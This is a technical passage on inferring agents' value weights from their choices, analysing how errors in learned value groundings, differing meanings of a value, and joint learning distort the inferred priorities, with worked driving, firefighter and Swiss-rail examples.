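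With equal variances, the regression subtracts 0.46 times the comfort weight, or 0.185, from each of the other two coefficients. Efficiency drops to 0.215 and sustainability to 0.015, which rescale to 0.93 and 0.07. The inferred weight on efficiency is therefore about fourteen times the weight on sustainability, when the driver's actual weight on efficiency is only twice as large.

The driver often turns down fast, economical roads because they are uncomfortable. Without comfort in the model, he seems less interested in speed and fuel. Both coefficients fall by the same amount in the regression, which leaves the smaller one close to zero. If he gave comfort a weight of 0.42 or more, with efficiency still counting double, the inferred sustainability weight would fall to zero. A modeller could then report that he doesn't care about sustainability, when the only mistake was leaving comfort off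 the list of values.

### Errors in particular places

A grounding can be accurate in most places and badly wrong in a few. The effect on the inferred weights depends less on the size of an error than on whether it changes how the agent's options compare.

Suppose both of the driver's routes end on the same street, and the learned sustainability score for that street is wrong. The error, however large it is, changes both routes' totals by the same amount, so it does not affect the comparison or the inferred weights.

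Now suppose the error is in the highway's sustainability score, which is 0.3 too low. The highway's sustainability lead over the city route drops from 0.8 to 0.5. To explain why the noisy driver takes the highway on 51.7% of trips, the learner has to lower the efficiency weight from 0.67 to 0.54.

Errors on routes that the agent never takes can also matter. Suppose a jammed back street has an efficiency score of −2.1 and a sustainability score of −8, and a driver who always takes the best route avoids it. If the grounding gave the street an efficiency score of −5 instead, the model would still predict that he avoids it, so the inferred weights would still be right. But if the grounding gave it an efficiency score of −1.0, the street would look as quick as the highway and more sustainable, and no positive sustainability weight could explain why he takes the highway. A modeller should therefore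 look especially for bad options that the grounding makes attractive.

A test on random pairs of trajectories may miss both of these harmful errors, because few random pairs involve the close decisions that determine the weights. It would be more informative to ask judges to compare the routes an agent took with the best alternatives according to the learned grounding.

How often an agent visits a state also limits what its behaviour can reveal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) bounds the largest error in an inferred reward function for agents that choose noisily but favour better actions. The bounds depend on how often the agent visits different states. For agents known only to have little regret over time, the paper finds that behaviour generally reveals no more than the preferred action in each state. These results concern the inferred reward, but they suggest that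 an agent's choices provide little protection against grounding errors in states it rarely visits.

Such errors can also cause problems after the weights have been inferred. A modeller might infer a driver's weights correctly from trips in one district, then use them in another where the sustainability scores are wrong. The route planner would give bad advice even though its weights for the driver were correct.

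### The one direct test

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested directly how errors in a learned grounding affect the weights. They first ran Algorithm 2 with the true grounding and recovered the six simulated firefighters' weights almost exactly. They then ran it again with the learned grounding. On average over ten runs, no weight was off by more than 0.002.

The table compares these results with a calculation for a grounding with a large mixing error, in which the proximity score is 0.8 proximity and 0.2 professionalism. The calculation uses the formula v = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w, and nobody has tested it in this environment. Weights are listed in the order professionalism, proximity.

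| True weights | Inferred with the learned grounding | Calculated with the mixed score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0.001, 1.000) | no allowed weights |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.201, 0.800) | (0, 1) |
| (0.4, 0.6) | (0.401, 0.601) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.601, 0.401) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.800, 0.201) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| (1, 0) | (1.000, 0.002) | (1, 0) |

In the real test, the learned models also predicted at least 99.2% of preferences over random pairs of trajectories for every agent. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues sampled trajectories from the learned policies and scored them with the true rewards, average alignment with each value was within about 0.02 of the original agents' averages.

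They also report that the average error in visit counts stayed below 0.005. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because it averages over every combination of state and action. With the 8,400 combinations in the accepted manuscript, an average error of 0.005 would add up to 42 visits by the manuscript's formula, and a trajectory has only 50 steps. The recovered weights are much stronger evidence that the learned grounding did little harm.

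Still, this was a mild test, because the learned grounding reproduced about 99% of preferences. The network was trained on plentiful exact labels, and its output range matched that of the true rewards, which left little room for a scale error. Nobody deliberately damaged the grounding to see how the weights would respond.

Roadworld adds nothing on this point, because its learned grounding contained hardly any error to pass on to the second stage.

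The Firefighters result therefore supports only the conclusion that a nearly perfect grounding leads to nearly perfect weights when everything else about the model is right. It doesn't show how quickly the weights get worse as the grounding does. This would be fairly easy to test, since Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have published their code. Researchers could blend a fifth of one reward into the other, halve a reward, add random error or train on a few hundred win-or-lose judgements, and then rerun Algorithm 2. If the weights moved much less than the calculation predicts, researchers would need to recheck the derivations in this field.

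### What the theory of misspecification adds

Theoretical work on inverse reinforcement learning is much less reassuring than the Firefighters result. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study a learner that assumes an agent turns its reward function into a policy by a rule f, when the agent actually follows a different rule g. The learner sees the agent's policy and picks a reward function that would produce the same policy under f. The assumed rule is robust if the chosen reward function is always close enough to the true one, for example by having the same optimal policies.

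One of their lemmas describes when this works. If f gives good enough answers when it is correct, it is robust to g exactly when g is equivalent to changing the reward function harmlessly and then applying f. The lemma is about reward functions, but the mixing error has the same structure. An agent with weights w behaves just as the learner would expect an agent with weights (Mᵀ)⁻¹w to behave. Replacing w with (Mᵀ)⁻¹w is harmless for predicting choices in the same environment, but not for finding out what the agent cares about.

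Skalse and Abate show that the assumption that agents always act optimally isn't robust to any misspecification. The Boltzmann-rational model, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its expected value, is more robust. It leads to a reward function with the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But they also show that none of the standard models is robust to a mistake about the environment's dynamics or the discount rate, which determines how much less an agent cares about later rewards.

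*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how large the resulting errors can be. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. Even an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount rate can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which means that the two functions are almost unrelated.

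These are worst cases, and they depend on the learner being able to choose from a very large set of reward functions. A learner that only adjusts a few weights has far fewer ways to go wrong. Suppose the driver counts the second half of each trip at 90%, while the learner assumes that he counts both halves fully. The city route's two stretches have the scores given earlier, and the highway's two stretches score (−0.9, −0.3) and (−1.2, −0.9). The inferred efficiency weight is then 0.66 if the better highway stretch comes first and 0.70 if it comes last, compared with a true weight of 0.67. These errors are far smaller than the worst case, though one example can't guarantee that they always will be.

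Skalse and Abate suggest in the 2024 paper that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still contains the true one. An error in the grounding can violate this condition. With the mixed sustainability score, no allowed weights represent the driver who gives efficiency a weight of 0.1. If a value is missing, the true reward function isn't a weighted sum of the learned ones. A fixed grounding therefore protects the weights from some mistakes about behaviour, but makes them depend on the grounding being right.

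*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Their experiments suggest that these errors shrink gradually as the model becomes more accurate.

Requiring the weights to sum to one can also create a problem, because it prevents the learner from scaling the whole reward function up or down. Skalse and Abate show that this scaling lets an unrestricted learner using the Boltzmann-rational model rank policies correctly even if it misjudges how consistent the agent is.

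For example, suppose the learned scores for both values are half the true scores. By Proposition 2, this grounding is equivalent to the true one. But the highway's total score must still lead by 0.067 to match the noisy driver, who takes the highway on 51.7% of trips. With the halved scores, the efficiency weight that produces this lead is 0.61 instead of 0.67. So even a formally equivalent grounding can change the inferred weights. Fitting the weights without a fixed total, as in an ordinary logistic regression, avoids this error if the modeller observes choices among more than two routes.

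## When agents mean different things by the same value

The two-stage method uses one grounding for all agents, which works only if they mean roughly the same thing by each value. But in Osman and d'Inverno's example of two uHelp communities, the single mothers took fairness to mean balanced give and take, while the volunteers who supported older people took it to mean an equal division of the work.

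Suppose one of these volunteers must choose between two rotas. The even rota gives every volunteer the same number of visits, mostly to people who never volunteer themselves. The reciprocal rota gives priority to members who have helped others, which leaves a few volunteers with most of the work. She chooses the even rota because she considers it fairer. A modeller who scores fairness by the mothers' definition will conclude that she traded some fairness for something else, such as a more efficient service.

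### How a difference in meaning looks like a difference in priority

Ana and Ben each give fairness and efficiency a weight of 0.5. Ana takes fairness to mean balanced give and take, which is also what the shared grounding measures. Ben takes it to mean an equal division of work, and his measure correlates at only 0.4 with the shared one. For simplicity, suppose that all scores have a variance of 1 and that efficiency is uncorrelated with both measures of fairness.

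A linear regression of Ben's preferences on the shared scores gives efficiency its correct coefficient of 0.5. Fairness gets only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, because the shared measure captures only the part of Ben's notion of fairness that correlates with it. Rescaled to sum to one, his weights are 0.29 for fairness and 0.71 for efficiency, while Ana's are 0.5 each. Ben and Ana care equally about fairness but disagree about what is fair, and the modeller would wrongly report that Ben cares much less about it than Ana does.

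A difference in meaning lowers only Ben's fairness weight, whereas random error in the fairness scores would have lowered it for both of them. As a result, Ben seems to care less about fairness.

If the scores are normally distributed, the fitted weights reproduce all of Ana's choices between random pairs of options but only about 78% of Ben's. This gap is a hint that something is wrong, but a modeller could easily attribute it to carelessness on Ben's part. Someone who shared Ana's idea of fairness, really had weights of 0.29 and 0.71, and picked at random a little under half the time would produce the same fitted weights and the same accuracy. Observing more of Ben's choices would not show which explanation is right.

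The distortion also depends on correlations that the modeller may not know. If Ben's kind of fairness usually comes at the expense of efficiency, with a correlation of −0.6, both coefficients are 0.2 and his estimated weights happen to be correct. If the correlation were more negative, he would seem to care more about fairness than Ana does. If his measure of fairness were uncorrelated with efficiency but slightly negatively correlated with the shared measure of fairness, the fairness coefficient would be negative. The model doesn't allow negative weights, so Ben would seem not to care about fairness at all.

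### The case for one grounding

People who grow up in the same society learn their values from similar sources, but they may still mean different things by the same value. In their 2025 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues appeal to sociologists such as Durkheim and Parsons, who called the process by which a society passes on its value systems "socialisation". The researchers also expect social groups to have different priorities because of the culture they grew up in, and that culture could just as well make them understand a value differently.

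The researchers' favourite example of consensus is medicine, where doctors work with four established principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Osman and d'Inverno are modelling these with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. They also describe how a hospital might reach agreement by electing a board of medics to settle its values. A grounding from such a board is a good standard for judging whether treatment decisions fit the hospital's values. It is less suitable for inferring an individual doctor's priorities, because a doctor who privately understands autonomy differently will be misread, as Ben was.

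A common grounding also makes it possible to compare agents, which is a reason to want a consensus but doesn't show that one exists. Ana's and Ben's weights had the same form, but comparing them gave a false result.

The strongest argument for a shared grounding is probably practical. If a hundred people each answer 50 questions about fairness, there are 5,000 comparisons for learning a shared grounding, but only 50 for learning each person's own. The Firefighters grounding took 10,000 comparisons per value. At that rate, nobody could learn a separate grounding for each person, and using a slightly wrong shared grounding may do less harm than using a hundred badly estimated individual ones.

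### Where the agreement breaks down

The researchers who make the assumption don't claim that it always holds. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that multicultural societies are an exception. They also cite the two meanings of fairness as a counterexample in their 2026 article, and they propose learning agent-dependent meanings in future work in their 2025 paper. In the formal model in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, every agent has its own grounding, and near-consensus is a further assumption.

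Even one person can mean different things by a value in different contexts. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues give the example of privacy, which can mean freedom from intrusion on one's solitude or control over how others collect, process and spread one's information. The second meaning is the relevant one on social media, so a grounding learned from questions about noisy neighbours would be of little use there.

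Meanings also change with experience. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a version of uHelp that measures give and take by how often a member is chosen to help. Some members keep volunteering but nobody picks them, so the app stops them from asking for help. The community then decides to count offers of help instead. In the same example, the single mothers see the other community's definition, like it, and add an equal division of work to their own. A modeller who kept using the original grounding would see their fairness weights fall after these changes, and might report that the mothers cared less about fairness when they had only thought harder about what it meant.

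### What coherence can and cannot detect

Coherence, the share of per-value comparisons that a grounding reproduces, is the existing measure of whether a consensus holds. In the 2025 paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the coherence of an alignment function Aᵢ with the judgements of n agents is

coherence(Aᵢ) = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n,

where dⱼ is the share of agent j's comparisons on value i that the function gets wrong:

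dⱼ = (1/|Dⱼ|) Σ δ(p(e, e′), y).

Dⱼ is the set of agent j's comparisons, y is the agent's answer, and p is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from Aᵢ. δ is 0 if p and y are on the same side of one half or both equal to it, and 1 otherwise. The coherence of a whole grounding is the average coherence of its values.

Each agent counts equally, however many questions they answered. This definition of coherence handles ties poorly. A learned function hardly ever gives a probability of exactly one half, so an agent who often answers "equally fair" lowers the coherence even if they mean the same thing by "fair" as everyone else.

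The measure does detect a deep split. If Ana's and Ben's scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.4, their meanings agree on about 63% of random pairs. If half of a society shares Ana's meaning and half shares Ben's, any function contradicts half of the agents on each of the other 37% of pairs. The highest possible coherence for fairness is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.37, or about 0.82.

A minority is much easier to miss. Suppose that 90 out of 100 agents share Ana's meaning and ten share Ben's. The shared fairness function makes no mistakes about the 90 and gets 37% of the others' comparisons wrong, so its coherence is 1 − 0.1 × 0.37, or 0.96. Everyone agrees on efficiency, so its coherence is 1, and the coherence of the grounding, which is the average of the two, is 0.98. Most modellers would be very happy with that figure, even though the fairness function is only moderately better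 than guessing for one agent in ten.

The same 0.96 would result if all 100 agents shared one meaning and each erred on 4% of the questions. Imperfect learning could also produce it. In simulations where every agent had the same true grounding, the best algorithm in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* reached a coherence of 0.967 for professionalism in Firefighters, but only 0.748 for comfort in a driving task. So a society whose agents all agree on what a value means can score lower than one with a dissenting minority.

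A modeller can tell these cases apart by looking at each agent's dⱼ separately, because slips cause a few errors in everyone's answers, whereas different meanings cause many errors in a few people's answers. The modeller needs to ask each person a fair number of questions. With 50 fairness comparisons, the shared function would typically reproduce about 32 of Ben's answers and 48 of a slightly careless Ana's. With only nine comparisons, about one in ten people who shared Ben's meaning would still match the shared function on at least eight.

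A high error rate might also mean that someone was answering at random. The modeller can check this by fitting a new fairness function to half of the dissenters' answers and testing it on the other half. The new function will predict those remaining answers much better than the shared function does if the dissenters share a meaning, but not if they are guessing. The modeller can compare people directly only if they judged some of the same pairs. The Swiss train travellers did not, since each saw different trips, according to the supplement to the 2025 paper.

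The Swiss data show another limit of the measure. The groundings had a coherence of 1.0 with labels that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had generated by rule, which does not show whether the travellers agreed on what comfort means. For all 388 travellers, the rule counted a trip as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In 28% of cases neither trip was better on both counts, so the rule did not rank them. These are the cases in which a traveller who hates changing trains might disagree with one who hates waiting.

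### Where to put the disagreement

A modeller who finds two meanings of fairness can represent them in several ways. The table shows Ben's description under each one in the original example, when efficiency is uncorrelated with both measures. The last row assumes that Ben also belongs to the mothers' community and adopts its definition of fairness there.

| Model | What fairness means in it | Ben's weights |
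|---|---|---|
| One shared grounding | Give and take | Fairness 0.29, efficiency 0.71 |
| A grounding for each group | Equal work, for Ben's group | Fairness 0.5, efficiency 0.5 |
| More specific labels | Two labels replace it | Give and take 0, equal work 0.5, efficiency 0.5 |
| Taxonomy | A mixture of properties, here only equal work | Fairness 0.5, efficiency 0.5 |
| Weights that vary by context | Give and take | Fairness 0.29 among the volunteers, 0.5 among the mothers |

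**Groundings for each group.** If each group has its own grounding, the disagreement about fairness goes entirely into what the word means, and the weights describe only priorities. No method by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues does this yet. Their methods group agents by value system and use a shared grounding, so people like Ben could form a group that supposedly cares little about fairness.

Learning what each agent means by a value (its grounding) would require comparisons from that agent for each value, because overall choices alone cannot separate meanings from priorities. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* comes close to the right design, with each simulated agent supplying 200 comparisons per value and 200 overall preferences. However, all the agents had the same grounding, so there were no differences in meaning to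 learn.

When each group has its own grounding of fairness, the groups' priorities are harder to compare, because fairness functions learned only from judgements about which option is fairer have no common scale. To compare priorities, a modeller could ask each person how much longer they would let people wait for help in exchange for moving from the rota they consider least fair to the one they consider fairest.

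If "fairness" is replaced with two more specific labels, "balanced give and take" and "equal division of work", Ana and Ben can agree on which rota divides the work more equally. Their disagreement is then about how much that matters, which their weights record. Each person's weights on the two labels add up to 0.5, so both give fairness in the broad sense the same weight.

Liscio and colleagues developed Axies, a method for finding labels suited to a context. Small groups of annotators read opinions that software has selected for variety and note the values behind them. They then merge their notes into one list, in which each value has a name, keywords and a defining goal. Two groups of three annotators applied the method to Dutch citizens' opinions about relaxing COVID-19 measures and about local energy policy.

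Liscio and colleagues conclude that the results do not depend on who applies the method, but the groups still gave some values different names. For COVID-19, one group listed fairness and the other listed equality. For energy, one group listed distributional justice and equal opportunities as separate values, while the other listed only fairness. A modeller who used that single label would be relying on everyone to understand it the same way.

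Two policy experts rated the context-specific values as more useful for decisions in their own context than ten general values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Their ratings suggest that the values are relevant, but not that people understand them in the same way. An exercise in which 72 crowd workers attached values to citizens' opinions gives better evidence of shared meaning, because people who understand a label alike should attach it to the same opinions. Liscio and colleagues found the context-specific labels more suitable for this task, judging suitability partly by how well the workers agreed.

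Per-value comparisons would test more directly whether splitting the label has worked. It has worked if both uHelp communities agree about which rota divides the work more equally but not about which is fairer. If they still disagree about which divides the work more equally, the new label is ambiguous too. The method depends on somebody noticing the ambiguity, and every extra label needs its own comparisons and weight.

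**Taxonomies.** In Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy, the nodes below fairness are its interpretations and the properties that measure them. Communities share these nodes but assign them different importance. The volunteers assign an importance of 0 to both properties that measure give and take, and 0.9 to equal division of work. After the mothers revise their definition, they assign 0.8 to one of the give-and-take properties and 0.7 to equal division.

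The meaning of fairness is therefore the set of weights on the branches below it, and its priority is the weight on fairness itself. The two are easy to confuse because Osman and d'Inverno require the importance of a node to be an average of the importance of the nodes below it. In their example, they remove branches with zero importance, so fairness gets the full 0.9 that the volunteers give to the branch for equal work. If a rejected branch had stayed in a simple average with that one, fairness would have got 0.45, and the volunteers would have seemed to care half as much about fairness merely because they rejected one definition of it.

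A learner could keep the two levels separate by using different data for each. It would learn the weights within fairness from judgements about which rota is fairer, and how much fairness matters relative to efficiency from overall choices. Properties that people write by hand also need checking. Osman and d'Inverno's printed formula for balanced give and take requires a member's requests divided by offers to be greater than 1, so a member who asked for help ten times and offered it once would count as fair.

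**Weights that vary by context.** *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) uses the same grounding for all agents and contexts, but makes each agent's weights depend on the context. A traveller might weight time heavily on business trips and lightly on holiday. The total for an entity e in context c is W(c)·G(e), where W(c) lists the agent's weights in that context and G(e) lists the entity's alignment scores.

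This seems right for the traveller, who presumably still considers the quicker train more time-efficient when on holiday. It is wrong for Ben in the last row of the table, who cares equally about fairness in both communities but defines it differently in each. The model would fit his choices better than one with fixed weights, and a modeller could wrongly conclude from this that his priorities depend on context.

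Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt propose limiting the number of contexts that can trigger different weights, because a person's priorities are unlikely to change between 9:00 and 9:01. This makes the weights more believable but doesn't help with Ben, who needs only two contexts. The paper contains no experiments and leaves for future work groundings that vary by context or agent. *On admissible behaviours for goal-oriented decision-making of value-aware agents* (Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues, 2023) had already examined how different groundings of values in different contexts affect which courses of action are acceptable, with water distribution as the example.

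To find out which model is right, a modeller would have to ask the same person the same per-value question in both contexts. If Ben calls the reciprocal rota fairer among the mothers and the even rota fairer among the volunteers, he means something different by fairness in each. If he gives the same answer in both contexts but stops choosing the fairer rota in one of them, his priorities have probably changed. If both his answers and his choices change, the modeller would have to learn a fairness function for each context before comparing the weights.

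## Learning groundings and weights together

In joint learning, agents' choices can correct the grounding as well as determine the weights. How much this helps depends on the data. Some methods use only overall choices, while others also use per-value comparisons. A learner given only overall choices can predict every choice correctly using scores that have little to do with the values they are named after.

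### What overall choices leave open

*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses only overall choices. It assumes that each comparison reflects a weighted sum of several rewards, with weights that the learner doesn't observe.

Let W be a table of weights with one row per agent, and let G(e) be the list of an entity's scores, one per value. Multiplying them gives WG(e), which lists every agent's total for that entity, and choices depend only on these totals. Now take any invertible matrix M, meaning a way of mixing the scores that another matrix, M⁻¹, reverses. Applying M and then M⁻¹ changes nothing, so

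WG(e) = W(M⁻¹M)G(e) = (WM⁻¹)(MG(e)).

The weights WM⁻¹ and the grounding MG(e) therefore give every agent the same total for every entity as the true weights and grounding. The Bradley-Terry probabilities are also the same, so no number of overall choices could distinguish the two versions. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* calls such models observationally equivalent. The proof also works for rewards R at each step, because a trajectory's scores are sums over its steps.

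The formula for the weights is the same as for a mixing error, but there M described a mistake in a grounding that the modeller had fixed in advance. Here the learner can end up with any M that gives allowed weights. The table shows four versions of the driver's value system, all with totals of −1.87 for the city route and −1.80 for the highway.

| Version | "Efficiency" (city, highway) | "Sustainability" (city, highway) | Weights |
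|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1.8, −2.1 | −2.0, −1.2 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Labels swapped | −2.0, −1.2 | −1.8, −2.1 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| Half the sustainability score subtracted from 1.5 times the efficiency score | −1.7, −2.55 | −2.0, −1.2 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| Everything under one label | −1.87, −1.80 | −2.0, −1.2 | 1, 0 |

In the last version, "efficiency" is simply a name for whatever the driver likes, and he appears to care about nothing else.

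With a single agent, the learner has even more freedom. It could add a score for scenery to the driver's efficiency function and subtract twice that score from his sustainability function without changing his totals. Data from a second driver with different weights would rule this out, because the two changes would not cancel for that driver. But any M would still work for both drivers, since it changes the shared grounding and adjusts each driver's weights to match.

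Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one excludes some matrices, but not enough to determine the weights. Suppose a society includes one person who cares only about efficiency and another who cares only about sustainability. A learner could give them weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) and compensate by exaggerating the contrast between the efficiency and sustainability scores. The driver's weights would become 0.6 and 0.4. A modeller would then wrongly conclude that nobody in this society cares about only one value.

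The same problem affects measures of success. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* defines a form of identifiability in which the learner recovers the possible directions of the weights to within a small angle. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to the number of rewards and inversely proportional to the square of the allowed angle. But those directions have meaning only relative to particular reward functions, because stretching or mixing the rewards changes which weights fit the choices, and usually the angles between those weights.

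*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) adds information by having a teacher compare two stretches of behaviour under stated weights. The learner then knows W, and if the stated weights vary enough, the identity is the only M that leaves all of them unchanged. This moves the difficulty to the teacher, who has to answer questions such as "Which route is better if efficiency counts for 0.3 and sustainability for 0.7?" These weights have no meaning until someone has chosen units for both values, so the teacher would already need a common scale in mind.

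*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* instead lets people answer that two options are incomparable because each is better on a different objective. This answer shows that the values conflict, which a forced choice would hide. It doesn't show which option is better on which value, so it can't be used to tell which learned score represents which value.

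### What per-value comparisons add

Comparing options on one value at a time shows which learned score goes with which value. Suppose the learned sustainability score is a times the true efficiency score plus b times the true sustainability score, with b positive. The highway is 0.8 better than the city route on sustainability and 0.3 worse on efficiency. If a judge says the highway is more sustainable, 0.8b − 0.3a must be positive, so a must be less than about 2.7 times b. This rules out swapped labels, but a can still be larger than b, so the "sustainability" score could still consist mostly of efficiency.

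Closer comparisons restrict the mixture more. Suppose one trip is only 0.1 better than another on sustainability and a full unit worse on efficiency. If judges still call it more sustainable, a must be less than a tenth of b. If they also call a trip more sustainable when it is 0.1 better on sustainability and a full unit better on efficiency, a must be greater than minus a tenth of b. Pairs in which the two values strongly agree never give an upper limit on a, however many the judges compare.

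With enough close comparisons for every value, each learned score has to follow its own value, and M can only stretch or shrink the scores. Per-value comparisons alone would still allow a learned function to bend, for example by exaggerating differences between good trips and understating those between bad ones. Noisy overall choices can rule this out if efficiency and sustainability vary independently, because a bend in one function then cannot cancel a bend in the other, and the totals are wrong for some trips. The best argument for joint learning is that the two kinds of data together can determine the shape of each function when neither does so alone.

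The relative scale of the values is harder to determine. For one noisy driver, any split of the weights still fits, because the learner can rescale the scores to compensate.

The learner can determine the scale from two drivers with different weights, but only under the strong assumption that both choose exactly as consistently as the Bradley-Terry model specifies. Suppose the second driver weights the two values equally. The learner requires each driver's weights to sum to one, and under that assumption only the true scale satisfies this requirement for both drivers.

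Suppose that the second driver is 20% more consistent than the first, so that his choices reflect coefficients of 0.6 and 0.6 instead of 0.5 and 0.5. The learner can fit both drivers perfectly by multiplying the efficiency scores by 0.75 and the sustainability scores by 3. The first driver's weights become 0.89 and 0.11, and the second driver's become 0.8 and 0.2. Every per-value comparison would still be correct, but the second driver, who cares equally about the two values, would appear to care four times as much about efficiency as about sustainability.

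If the drivers never make mistakes, their choices don't reveal the size of their totals, and the scale remains undetermined no matter how many drivers there are.

### The two-level problem

In their 2025 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use both kinds of data and give priority to the per-value comparisons. Agents share one grounding but fall into groups with different weights, and representativeness measures how well this model fits their choices:

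representativeness = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n,

where dⱼ is the share of agent j's overall choices that the value system of j's group gets wrong. It counts errors in the same way as coherence does for per-value comparisons.

Adding groups nearly always improves representativeness, since in the extreme each agent could have its own group. A second measure, conciseness, therefore tracks how different the groups are. It is the smallest share of comparisons on which any two groups' value systems disagree. A conciseness of zero means that the value systems of at least two groups give identical predictions.

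The learning problem has two levels. The inner level looks for a grounding with the highest possible coherence. The outer level uses such a grounding and looks for the weights, groups and assignment that maximise

conciseness / (1 − representativeness).

The researchers call this ratio the Dunn index, after a measure of how well separated clusters are.

Coherence doesn't depend on the weights, so the inner level could in principle be solved first. The levels interact only because many groundings can have the same coherence. In the three-option example described earlier, two groundings ranked the options correctly on each value, but with one of them, no weights could reproduce the agent's overall ranking. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use this example to argue that a learner shouldn't settle on the first coherent grounding it finds. Their printed formula includes no rule for choosing among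 equally coherent groundings, but their argument requires choosing the one that fits overall choices best.

This argument depends on win-or-lose labels. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used exact labels in their tests on individual agents. With those labels, the comparisons determine how far apart the options are, so the misleading grounding would not have been perfectly coherent with the degrees of preference.

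### Assigning agents and updating the model

The 2025 algorithm looks for an approximate solution by repeating three steps:

1. Assign each agent to the group whose value system best reproduces its choices.
2. Adjust the grounding and the groups' weights by gradient descent on a combined loss.
3. Adjust the multipliers, which set how heavily errors on per-value comparisons count.

The combined loss is

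L = L_choices − L_groups + λ₁L₁ + … + λₘLₘ.

L_choices is the cross-entropy loss on overall choices. L_groups measures the difference between the predictions of the two most similar groups, and subtracting it encourages the groups to differ. L₁ to Lₘ are the losses on per-value comparisons, and λ₁ to λₘ are their multipliers. The formulas in both papers on societies subtract the per-value terms, which would reward errors in the grounding, but the pseudocode in the 2026 supplement adds them.

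When a value's coherence drops below the best level reached so far, that value's multiplier rises by a small step size times the value's loss. When coherence is back at its best level, the multiplier slowly decays. This lets the learner use overall choices to improve the grounding, but the penalty grows once doing so lowers coherence.

The gradient shows how the two kinds of data compete. For one pair of options, the push on the difference in value i's scores is

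wᵢ(y − p) + λᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ),

leaving aside the term that separates groups. Here y is the agent's overall choice and p is the predicted probability of that choice, while yᵢ and pᵢ are the corresponding numbers for the per-value comparison. An overall choice therefore changes a value's meaning in proportion to that value's weight.

Suppose our driver takes the highway but says that the city route is more efficient. Under the true value system, the model gives the highway a probability of 0.517 overall and 0.426 on efficiency. The overall choice pushes the highway's efficiency score up relative to the city route's, with a strength of 0.67 × 0.483, or 0.32. The per-value comparison pushes it down with a strength of 0.426 times the multiplier. In the 2025 experiments the multipliers start at 0.01, so the overall choice is at first about 75 times as strong. The per-value comparison is stronger only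 when the multiplier exceeds about 0.76.

Alternating between assignment and updates can get stuck, because weights fitted to a poor first assignment can lead to the same assignment again. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore keep a collection of candidate solutions. They sometimes alter one by adding or removing a group, moving agents between groups at random, or adding noise to the grounding and the weights. They then continue training from the altered solution and keep the better results.

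### What the Swiss travellers' choices showed

The researchers tested the algorithm on the choices of the 388 Swiss train travellers. Each traveller chose between two trips nine times, for a total of 3,492 choices. The researchers gave the model each trip's travel time, cost, number of changes and interval between trains, and used it to explain the choices in terms of time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

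With a single group, the algorithm reached perfect coherence and reproduced 80.7% of the choices. It gave comfort a weight of 0.99 and the other two values almost none. Taken at face value, these weights mean Swiss travellers hardly care how long a trip takes or what it costs.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest another explanation. The rule that generated the comfort labels left 28% of the pairs unranked, so the labels did not constrain the model's comfort scores for those pairs. The comfort network took all four features as input, including time and cost. On the unranked pairs, its scores could therefore reflect whatever travellers chose rather than comfort, as the "efficiency" scores did in the last row of the driver's table.

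This is probably only part of the explanation. If comfort alone determined the model's predictions, even perfect predictions for the unranked pairs would account for only 28 percentage points of the 80.7%. The travellers would have had to pick the more comfortable trip, as the rule defined it, in at least 73% of the other cases. A tiny weight also doesn't prove that a value had no influence. The networks had no lower limit on their scores, so a large spread in time scores could make up for a small weight on time.

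In the supplement to the 2025 paper, the researchers report three other ways of fitting a single model to the same data.

| Method | Choices reproduced | Coherence (time, cost, comfort) | Weights (time, cost, comfort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint learning | 80.7% | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0, 0, 0.99 |
| Joint learning with multipliers fixed at 0.01 | 89.5% | 0.64, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 |
| Sequential learning | 75.0% | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | not reported |
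| Learning from overall choices, ignoring values | 96.4% | about 0.5 or lower | none |

The method that ignored values predicted choices best, but its scores matched the per-value comparisons no better than chance. With multipliers fixed at a low level, predictions were almost nine percentage points better than the full method's, but the time score contradicted more than a third of the comparisons about which trip was quicker. The weights in that row look much more believable than a weight of 0.99 on comfort, but the 0.15 weight on "time" is weak evidence of how much travel time matters, because the time score is so often wrong about which trip is quicker.

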